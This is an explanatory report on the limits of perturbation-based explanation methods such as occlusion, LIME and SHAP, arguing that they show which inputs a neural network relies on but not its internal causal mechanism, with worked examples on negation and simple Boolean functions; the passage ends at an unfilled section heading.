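# The limits of perturbation-based explanations as evidence of causal mechanism in neural networks

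## What do "feature reliance" and "causal mechanism" mean?

An analyst produces a perturbation-based explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction by altering or removing parts of the input, recording how the output changes, and reporting which parts mattered. LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for this, and people use them on text, images and tables. Neither needs access to the inside of the model, which is largely why they are popular.

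Such a tool measures *feature reliance*, meaning that a model's output depends on a given part of the input when that part is changed in a stated way. People who ask for an explanation often want more than this. They want to know how the model computed its answer, or why the predicted outcome happens, and both are questions about causal mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, note that methods like LIME and SHAP show which inputs influence a prediction but not how the model processes them.

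### Networks, features and scores

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before it. Layers consist of components, the smallest of which is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as "replace anything below zero with zero". Developers choose the network's layout, but nobody writes down the method it uses to get its answers. That method comes from a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the right ones.

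A component's *activation* is the value it takes on a particular input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations differ from one input to the next.

Most current language models are transformers, a design with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one word's position in the text to another's. Blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. If h stands for the running total as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

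h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and passes h″ to the next layer.

In this report, a *feature* is a part of the input that an analyst can change separately, such as a word, an image patch, or a table column. Researchers who study network internals also use the word for a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept. Here, *internal feature* refers to such a direction.

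The last layer produces an *output score* for each possible answer. A sentiment classifier, which sorts text by whether it expresses approval, has one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and its answer is the one with the higher score. A change in the input can therefore shift the scores a lot without changing the answer.

An *intervention* sets some variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. Deleting a word is an intervention on the input, and forcing a neuron's activation to zero during a computation is an intervention on a component.

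### What deleting "not" shows

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs "negative" for "The film was not good" but "positive" when "not" is deleted. Nothing else changed, so the output for this sentence relies on "not", at least compared with having no word there. This is a valid experimental result about the model.

It fits at least two ways of computing the answer. A counting rule gives every word a fixed value, say +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", −3 for "not" and 0 for the rest, and adds up the values. A combining rule gives "good" and "bad" the same values but reverses the sign of a word's value when "not" applies to it.

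| Sentence | Counting rule | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|
| The film was good | +2 | +2 |
| The film was not good | −1 | −2 |
| The film was bad | −2 | −2 |
| The film was not bad | −5 | +2 |

On the top two rows, which are all that the deletion experiment covers, the rules give the same verdicts.

Some real networks behave like the counting column. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) describes a sentiment classifier that turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and passes the average through a few layers. Shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change the average, so it cannot change the output. The network still classified 86.3% of sentences correctly on a standard test set of film reviews. Its output for the single word "not" was strongly negative. It correctly classified "this movie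 was not good" as negative, but it also classified "the movie was not bad" as negative. The match with the counting rule is loose, because the later layers are nonlinear and a word's effect can depend on the other words in the sentence. An analyst who tried only the deletion in "not good" would have seen the same result as from a network that handles negation correctly.

Testing "not bad" as well would have exposed the network's error, but not the computation that produced it. Iyyer and colleagues ran the same sentences through a second network, which builds up its representation of a sentence phrase by phrase along a grammatical tree and so, unlike the first, has a step that can combine "not" with "bad". This network also labelled "not bad" negative, though less strongly, and it gave "good", "bad" and "not good" the same labels as the first network did. It scored 86.6% on the full test set.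 The two networks are designed to compute in quite different ways, but an analyst who saw only their labels for these sentences could not tell them apart.

### A network as a causal model

Causal language needs care here because, in one sense, a network's causes are already known. The usual formal tool for describing causes is the *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model. The equation computes the variable's value from those that feed directly into it, called its parents.

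The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero if it is not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat, if it is on the grill, cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the gas connected, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone intervenes to hold the flame at 1 regardless of the gas level, the meat comes out rare. The model represents this intervention by replacing the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and leaving every other equation unchanged. The gas level, which is a cause of the flame, stays at 3 because an intervention affects only the variables that depend on the one it sets.

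A trained network already has this form. Its variables are the input features, the activations and the output scores. The parents of an activation are the values that feed into it, and its equation is a weighted sum followed by a simple rule. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the graph of a network's computation as its causal graph. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, similarly treats the particular input as the source of the values that come from outside the model, and the layers and outputs as the variables that the equations determine.

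The grill's equations are a simplification and could be wrong; they leave out oxygen, for example. A network's exact equations are stored in a file, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about it. Researchers can also set any activation to any value and rerun the computation exactly, which no one can do with a brain, the weather or an economy.

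A network's equations predict every output and the effect of every intervention, but there are too many of them for a person to understand. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about eight billion weights, and reading its equations wouldn't tell a person how it handles "not". People want an account of mechanism to be a much shorter causal model that is still true of the network and has a few variables a human reader can interpret. One candidate is "Find the adjective, check whether 'not' applies to it, reverse the sign if so". This short model also has variables and equations, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same definition of a causal model for symbolic programs and neural networks. That shared definition makes it possible to check whether the short model matches the network.

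A perturbation experiment is limited because the analyst changes the model's inputs and records its outputs, but doesn't record how the variables in between respond.

### Relevance, role and organisation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers of science now share a minimal definition in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they bring about some phenomenon. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a mere sum, in which each part contributes its amount and the total is the result. The counting rule is such a sum. In the combining rule, "not" modifies "good", and the result depends on which word "not" applies to.

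For a neural network, then, the *model mechanism* is the set of internal parts involved, what each of them does, and how they combine to turn inputs into outputs. Evidence about it comes in pieces, and researchers can easily take one piece for the whole. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish three claims that one might make:

- A component is *causally relevant* if changing it changes the behaviour.
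- A component has a particular *role* if it performs a particular operation, such as reversing a sign.
- The roles have a particular *organisation* if they depend on one another in a particular way.

A model can rely on a feature consistently and still often favour the wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight language models on 648 pairs of prompts they had written, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". Adding "not" shifted the scores towards the answer that fits the negated prompt in 95.1% to 97.8% of pairs, depending on the model, which is very consistent feature reliance. Yet the fitting answer scored higher than its rival on only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated prompts. One model, for example, completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

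To find which components mattered, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention a few layers at a time. They restricted the heads to the first token of the prompt and the current token, so the heads could not bring in information from the words between. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Doing it around layer 17 *raised* accuracy, because heads there were promoting the answer that would have been right without the "not". Disabling attention in much later layers made little difference. These results show which layers affect accuracy, but not what the attention heads around layer 14 contribute.

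Two accounts could explain that role. On the suppression account, the model boosts every word related to the subject and then suppresses those that have the negated property. On the construction account, it builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" itself boosts words for solids and liquids. Disabling layer 14 would reduce accuracy under either account, so to choose between them, the researchers looked at which vocabulary words the attention outputs raise and lower. In more than 80% of examples, the raised words included some related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, the lowered words included some related to the original concept. They conclude that both processes operate and that construction is more prominent.

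The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Another language model judged which words counted as related, and an example passed if just one related word was among the ten most strongly raised at any of the layers examined. The percentages measure how often the researchers found a trace of each process, not how much each contributes to the answer.

The claim about organisation is stronger still. According to Zhou and colleagues, early attention layers bring information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase, middle attention layers carry a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs boost the words that answer it. The support for these steps is uneven. For the early step, a simple classifier could detect "not" from the activations almost perfectly by layer 4, which shows that the information is present but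 doesn't establish that the model uses it at that point. For the late step, the researchers checked about 20 examples by hand and found internal features consistent with their account in 8.

Knowing what each part of a system does does not always reveal how the parts are organised. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in which it took two interventions to find this out. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts which movement is coming. The two sides appear to do the same job, but they might work independently or back each other up. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can maintain the activity, and an intact side can restore it in the other.

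### The model's mechanism and the world's

"Mechanism" can also mean the *world mechanism*, the causal process outside the network that produced the data or the outcome the model was trained to predict.

Suppose the classifier in the film review example predicts the star rating that the reviewer gave. The reviewer disliked the film, and this opinion led to both the words "not good" and the two-star rating. The words produce activations in the model, which lead to a predicted rating. Deleting "not" from the text changes the prediction but not the reviewer's opinion or the two stars, so the word is a cause of the model's output but not of the actual rating.

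Karimi distinguishes the two by which system a question is about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world in which people apply, and its answer comes from a causal model of that world. A question about a classifier's architecture or feature weights is about the causal model of the classifier. The two kinds of question can sound alike, especially when the explanation is a ranked list of column names such as "income" and "age".

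Examining the network's internal computations does not close this gap. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may use representations or computations that differ from the ones that generated its training data, and that a mechanism found inside it is therefore at most a source of hypotheses about the domain. Testing those hypotheses takes new data, experiments or measurements from outside the model. A researcher could trace every step by which a classifier turns "not good" into two stars without learning why the reviewer disliked the film.

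## How do perturbation methods score features?

Perturbation methods share the basic test that an element of the input counts as important if removing it changes the output considerably (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021, *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*).

Most models need a value in every input position, so an analyst who removes a feature has to put something in its place. This replacement, called the *baseline*, can be a fixed value, such as zero or a grey patch, or a range of values drawn from other data.

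*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) specifies each of 26 published methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to track, and how to condense the results into an explanation. Any option for one choice works with any option for the others, and the paper recombines them into more than 60 new methods.

### Occlusion

To compute an occlusion score, the analyst replaces one feature with its baseline, leaves the rest of the input alone, and subtracts the new output from the old one:

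score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

Here x is the original input and f(x) is the model's output for it. A positive score means the feature raised the output compared with the baseline, and a negative score means the feature lowered it.

The method comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. They wanted to know whether the classification depended on the object or just the background. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

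Each occlusion score measures how the output changes when one feature is removed and all the others are kept. If two features can substitute for each other, removing only one may change nothing. Testing every combination of features would address this, but Ivanovs and colleagues point out that it quickly requires too much computation. An input with 20 features has more than a million combinations of present and absent features. LIME and SHAP use many combinations without running all of them.

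### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is to imitate the model near one input with a much simpler model that a person can read. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing (deleted words, greyed-out patches), and run the model on every copy.
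3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear formula, a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, to the model's outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. Close copies count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of parts keeps the formula short.

The coefficient bᵢ is the score of part i. It estimates how much including that part adds to the output for inputs similar to the original.

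Ribeiro and colleagues used a perturbation method to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The explanation exposed a serious fault that could not be seen from the accuracy figure, and finding it required no knowledge of the classifier's internal workings.

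The researchers also state two limits. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain it. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the original input, there may be no linear formula that fits it well. The analyst can measure this second problem by comparing the formula's predictions with the model's outputs on the altered copies.

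### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. Applied to a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. Suppose the analyst starts from the baseline and restores the features one at a time in a random order. Each feature changes the output by some amount when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. As a formula,

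φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and d is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are missing, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S are added before i.

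Under the combining rule, "good" is worth +2, "not" reverses it, and "not" alone is worth nothing, so the output for "The film was not good" is −2. Adding "good" first raises the output from 0 to +2, while adding it after "not" lowers the output from 0 to −2. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0. Adding "not" first changes nothing, and adding it second moves the output from +2 to −2, so its value is −2. The two values add up to the output, as Shapley values always do when the baseline output is zero. But a reader who sees a score of 0 for "good" could easily conclude that the model ignores the word, even though adding it changes the output in both orders.

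Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. They considered all explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The scores and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the feature's score does not fall.

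The proof assumes that the analyst has already chosen v, so it does not show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, as people sometimes claim. The choice of v determines what a missing feature means, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is often the most consequential choice. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the values of the features in S. To estimate it, they usually treat the features as independent and replace the missing ones with values from other data.

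Calculating Shapley values exactly is generally impractical for more than about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead uses LIME's regression with different weights, chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the analyst runs every combination of features. In practice, the analyst runs only a sample of combinations, so the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

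### Permutation importance and counterfactual explanations

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP usually explain a single prediction, whereas permutation importance describes a model's performance over a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each row gets another row's value for that feature, and measures how much the model's error rises. The replacement values are real, but shuffling breaks their relationship to the rest of the row.

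The resulting score depends on how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy, as well as how much the model relies on it. Suppose a model's outputs vary strongly with a column of pure noise. Shuffling the column changes many individual outputs but leaves the average error about the same, because the shuffled values are as uninformative as the originals. The column's importance is then about zero even though the model relies on it.

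To find a counterfactual explanation, an analyst chooses a desired output and searches for a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that produces it. Penzel and Denzler's *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper for the 2026 WACV computer-vision conference, describes the visual version as showing which parts of the input need to change to produce a specific prediction. For the review, "delete 'not'" is a counterfactual explanation of the verdict "negative". The search determines the replacement values, and the result is an altered input, with no score for each feature.

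### Three functions, five methods

A model with two features, each 0 or 1, shows what these summaries lose. The analyst wants to explain its output at (1,1) with (0,0) as the baseline, so replacing a feature means changing it from 1 to 0. The model might compute AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1; OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is; or MATCH, which outputs 1 if the two are equal. Each function outputs 0 otherwise, and all three output 1 at (1,1).

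For AND, replacing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an occlusion score of 1. For OR, the remaining feature keeps the output at 1, so each scores 0, even though OR depends only on these two features.

Shapley values correct this, because they also count what a feature does when the other is missing. With two features, the formula for the first one reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)].

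For AND this average is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and for OR it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The second feature gets the same value by symmetry. The averages are equal even though a feature changes the output under AND only when the other is present, and under OR only when the other is missing.

| Result at (1,1) | AND | OR | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME-style coefficients | ⅔, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓ |
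| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Permutation importance | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | ½, ½ |
| Smallest change that flips the output | either feature | both features | either feature |

The LIME row assumes a fit to all four possible inputs, with an input's weight halved for each feature replaced. The permutation row assumes that the four inputs are equally common and that the model starts with no errors, so the number is the expected error rate after shuffling.

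In every row, two of the three functions get the same result. All the numbers are exact, so better estimation would not distinguish those two functions. Each function has four outputs, one for each input, and two scores are too few to represent them all. With ten features that are either present or missing, ten scores summarize 1,024 outputs.

Shapley values lose the *interaction* between two features, an effect that belongs to the pair and not to either feature. AND equals x₁x₂, while OR equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so the interaction term is x₁x₂ in AND and −x₁x₂ in OR. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, Shapley values split each interaction evenly among its members. Each feature therefore gets ½ in both cases: half of +1 under AND, and 1 of its own minus half of 1 under OR.

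An analyst can recover the difference between AND and OR by also scoring the pair. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes one rule, which takes a feature's Shapley value when the other feature is always present and subtracts its value when the other is always absent. This gives 1 − 0 = +1 for AND and 0 − 1 = −1 for OR. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), adding terms for successively larger groups eventually reproduces v exactly. For ten features, however, that can take 1,023 terms, which is too many for a useful summary. Even a complete record of outputs determines only the function, and different networks may compute the same function in different ways.

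### Changing an input is already an intervention

Perturbation methods mostly do find causes, and not just correlations, when the question is how a model's input affects its output, though critics often say otherwise. The analyst sets a feature herself, holds the others fixed and runs the model, instead of waiting for the feature to vary on its own. This is the best argument in the methods' favour. Covert and colleagues trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect except one.

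Two papers from 2019 put this argument in formal terms. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network as a structural causal model and define the *individual causal effect* of setting feature i to the value α:

effect = (output with feature i set to α) − (output with no intervention).

If α is the baseline, this is the occlusion score with its sign reversed.

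*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) starts from the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality, in which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict. The definition assumes that the cause comes before the effect and that the data include every relevant variable. Researchers cannot verify these assumptions from economic records alone, but both hold for a model because its inputs come before its output in the computation and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else affects the output.

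An analyst can measure the effect of changing an input directly, by running the model on the original input and then on the altered one with everything else identical. The difference in an output between the two runs is the total effect of that change on that output. A medical researcher has to estimate a drug's effect by comparing groups, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug under otherwise identical conditions.

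In LIME, the analyst chooses at random which parts of the input to remove, as in a randomised experiment, so no hidden factor can link a part's presence to the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that LIME relies on regression, which mainly captures correlations. Their worry is fair for ordinary data, where an unseen factor may drive both variables, but LIME's random removals prevent this. The linear formula may still fit badly, which is a different problem from confounding.

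Sarpong and Commey object more broadly that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for claims about the world mechanism, and for SHAP when v(S) is an expectation that depends on correlations in the data. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so at (1,1) the unused x₂ gets a Shapley value of ¼. That calculation involves no intervention on x₂. But they also note in their survey that filling in missing features with reference values corresponds to an intervention, so the causal claim stands for methods that do this.

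The claim applies only to a particular input, replacement and output. The effect of a strange replacement is real even when it reveals little about how the model treats ordinary inputs.

### Recent methods that describe themselves as causal

Newer methods choose their replacements more carefully. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PdCR, or "perturbation-driven causal reasoning", which explains networks that outline structures in medical images, such as skin lesions or retinal blood vessels. The analyst picks a small region of interest and asks which other parts of the image affect the network's outline there.

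Grey squares and blurring work poorly on such images, which often contain dark or featureless areas already. PdCR instead replaces each patch of 8 × 8 pixels with blocks cut at random from other images in the same dataset. Let M₀ be the accuracy score for the region in the original image, and Mₜ the score after the t-th replacement. The patch's *average treatment effect* is then

ATE = (1/N) × Σ (Mₜ − M₀), with N = 50 replacements.

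A negative average means the patch had been helping. To save time, the researchers first try three replacements and drop the patch if none moves the score by at least 0.02.

The term comes from medicine, where each patient receives only one treatment and averaging over many patients makes up for that. PdCR doesn't need an average for this purpose, because the network can process both versions of every image. It instead averages over replacement blocks, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

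Jiang and colleagues applied PdCR to 12 networks and found, surprisingly, that patches that hurt the outline were about as common as patches that helped. This is a causal finding about the networks. For U-Net, a standard segmentation network, 14.5% of patches in the skin images helped, 14.8% hurt, and the rest had no detectable influence.

The researchers go further when they describe the networks' "mechanisms". One of the 12 networks, MCU-RE, combines convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, with Mamba layers, which process the image as a sequence. On skin lesions, distant patches affected its output, which the researchers describe as Mamba-like scanning. On retinal vessels, mostly nearby patches affected its output, and they describe the network as behaving more like a convolutional one. The maps support the claim about distance, but they don't establish which layers produced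 these patterns, because PdCR treats everything between the image and the outline as a black box. For example, the Mamba layers might have passed on mostly local information in the vessel images. Someone would have to intervene on the layers to find out.

Penzel and Denzler change a property of the whole object instead of a patch. For example, an image-editing model darkens a dog's fur in small steps, and the analyst records a classifier's output at each step. Their score is the average absolute change in output per step. Small steps matter because an effect may reverse along the way. An age classifier's estimate might rise as hair turns from brown to grey, then fall as the hair turns platinum blonde.

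To test the method, they trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur in a picture of a light-furred dog changed the predictions of both biased classifiers but not that of the ordinary one. This would be hard to tell from the scores alone, which were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier's output also moved, but not enough to change its prediction. Across all the test images of dark-furred cats, the biased classifiers' scores were two to three times as high as the ordinary one's.

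Penzel and Denzler also used their score to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the biased classifiers, it was right 82% to 84% of the time, against at most 68% for six other methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. Their score had an advantage, because it is computed from the classifier's outputs during the same edit whose effect it predicts. The experiment's main strength is that it tests a named property. A LIME map can highlight the dog's body, but it doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture mattered. However, the analyst must think of the property first and check that the editing model changed nothing else.

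### The route from input to output

However good the replacement, a total effect combines the effects along every path from the input to the output. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the output through one neuron and subtracts 3 through another. Replacing the feature leaves the output unchanged, so its score is zero even though both neurons depend on it.

Some causal attribution methods deliberately ignore the steps between a network's inputs and outputs. Before calculating any effects, Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute the equation of each hidden neuron into the equations that use it, until only inputs and outputs remain. They count it as an advantage that the scores then do not depend on how a network implements its function. This is an advantage for finding out which features matter, but the substitution removes the mechanism that a mechanistic explanation would need to describe. The scores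 also do not distinguish AND from OR. If 0 and 1 are equally likely for both features, setting either feature to 1 has an average causal effect of ¼ under both functions.

As the grey square moved, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the network's output and the activity of the group of fifth-layer neurons that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a car, this group responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the group responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog. A map of occlusion scores for the output would not have shown that the lettering or the faces produced such strong activity. The recordings also could not show what that activity contributed to the output, because the researchers had changed only the picture and not the neurons.

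## When do the scores misreport what the model relies on?

Perturbation scores leave out the route from input to output, and they do not always report even feature reliance correctly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. The scores are usually calculated correctly, but they often measure something slightly different from what the reader assumes.

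### Replacements that add evidence

Analysts cover parts of a photograph with grey squares to remove information, but the network also responds to the squares. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking any small part of an image could make convolutional networks output the wrong class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces one of the examples, a photograph of a flatworm. With regions missing, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, whether the missing regions were important, unimportant or randomly selected. "Crossword puzzle" is a plausible label for a picture full of random squares. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, either kept its original answer or gave a reasonable label for what was still visible.

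LIME fits its formula to the model's outputs on masked copies of the input, so if those outputs depend on the pattern of the mask, the coefficients do too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that LIME's explanations can then become inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

Masking part of an input may lower a model's output because the masked input is unlike anything in its training data, not because the model lost the information under the mask. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for models that read documents, notes that this problem is harder to avoid when the input combines several kinds of data, because each kind needs its own baseline and nobody knows in advance which combination disturbs the model least.

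Text has no obvious blank either. Most language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), such models never learn to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information. The model in that paper learns by filling in masked tokens, so it does learn to treat the mask symbol as missing information. This is a good solution for designing a new model, but it doesn't help with one already in use.

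A baseline can also hide reliance. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with no savings, and the analyst uses zero as the baseline. For an applicant with no savings, the replacement changes nothing, so savings get an occlusion score of zero even though the lack of them caused the refusal. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a function that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores a third feature, x₃. The input is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0). No mixture of the two makes x₁ − x₂ greater than 1, so the output is always 0 and every feature scores 0. x₁ therefore gets the same score as the ignored x₃, even though raising x₁ to 3 would change the output.

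The usual checks on explanations have the same problem. A common check, described in an overview by DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, removes features in order of their scores and measures how fast the model's performance falls. A sharp early fall counts in the explanation's favour. But each removed feature must again be replaced with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of replacement, or baseline, favours some attribution methods over others. Even for a simple linear model, which method came out best depended on which common baseline was used.

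### Correlated features

Replacing missing features with values from real data avoids grey squares. When features are correlated, however, the analyst has to choose between two main ways of selecting those values.

*Interventional* Shapley values, also called marginal ones, draw the missing features from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the features present. This can create unrealistic inputs, such as an eight-year-old with a mortgage. *Conditional* Shapley values draw only from cases that match the features present. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a feature can receive credit because it carries information about another feature.

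The model in the earlier example outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which always equals x₁ in the data. At (1,1), x₂ had a conditional Shapley value of ¼. Under the interventional rule, its value is 0, because setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at 0 half the time and the expected output stays at ½. The table adds two more models that give the same output as the first on every input in the data.

| Model | Interventional values at (1,1) | Conditional values at (1,1) |
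|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| x₂ | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5½, −5 | ¼, ¼ |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the first model to argue that only the interventional version is right. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers fed into the model. A person's height and weight may affect each other or share a cause, but this is irrelevant to explaining the model's output, because the numbers fed in are its only causes. To find the effect of one number, the analyst sets it and lets the others vary as they normally do. On this view, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee used in place of conditional expectations was the correct method, and attempts to improve it made it worse.

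Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where the coefficients show how the model relies on each feature. They defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The interventional scores came closer to this standard in simulated data with three and ten features, and in 1,000 runs on data from smartphone motion sensors. For a linear model, however, this standard is the interventional Shapley value. The tests therefore show how far conditional scores can stray from it, but they cannot settle which definition to prefer.

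The last row of the table illustrates critics' objection to the interventional version. The scores of 5½ and −5 are large because the model outputs 11 at (1,0) and −10 at (0,1), inputs that never occur. The scores describe the function correctly but are almost useless for understanding the decisions it will make. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, because interventional scores depend on out-of-distribution inputs and conditional scores require a further model of how the features are related.

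The best-known reply to Janzing and colleagues is that the choice depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two versions in three settings:

- In health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional scores gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. Interventional scores gave it none.
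- For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more.
- For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

The gene experiment concerns what produced the outcome, not which features the model uses. The other two settings do concern the model's reliance on features, and both favour interventional scores. Defenders of conditional scores mostly want to measure something else, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes as the model's dependence on the information a feature carries. This can be useful. If a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps postcode, a conditional score for ethnicity may reveal that the model still uses it indirectly, though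 Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such substitutes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which includes a feature's effects through other features but requires a causal account of how the features affect one another.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default. With the default settings, impossible inputs are therefore a bigger concern than credit for unused features, though people may not notice the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes work, analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

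Correlated features can also make importance rankings change when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that the ranking was unstable across retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that, when features are collinear, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable across retraining and order every feature. But two versions of a model may rely on different features, in which case both rankings are right. The instability is therefore a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a fact about the data, but it does not show that the scores misdescribe any particular model.

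### Why complete and linear scores can fail

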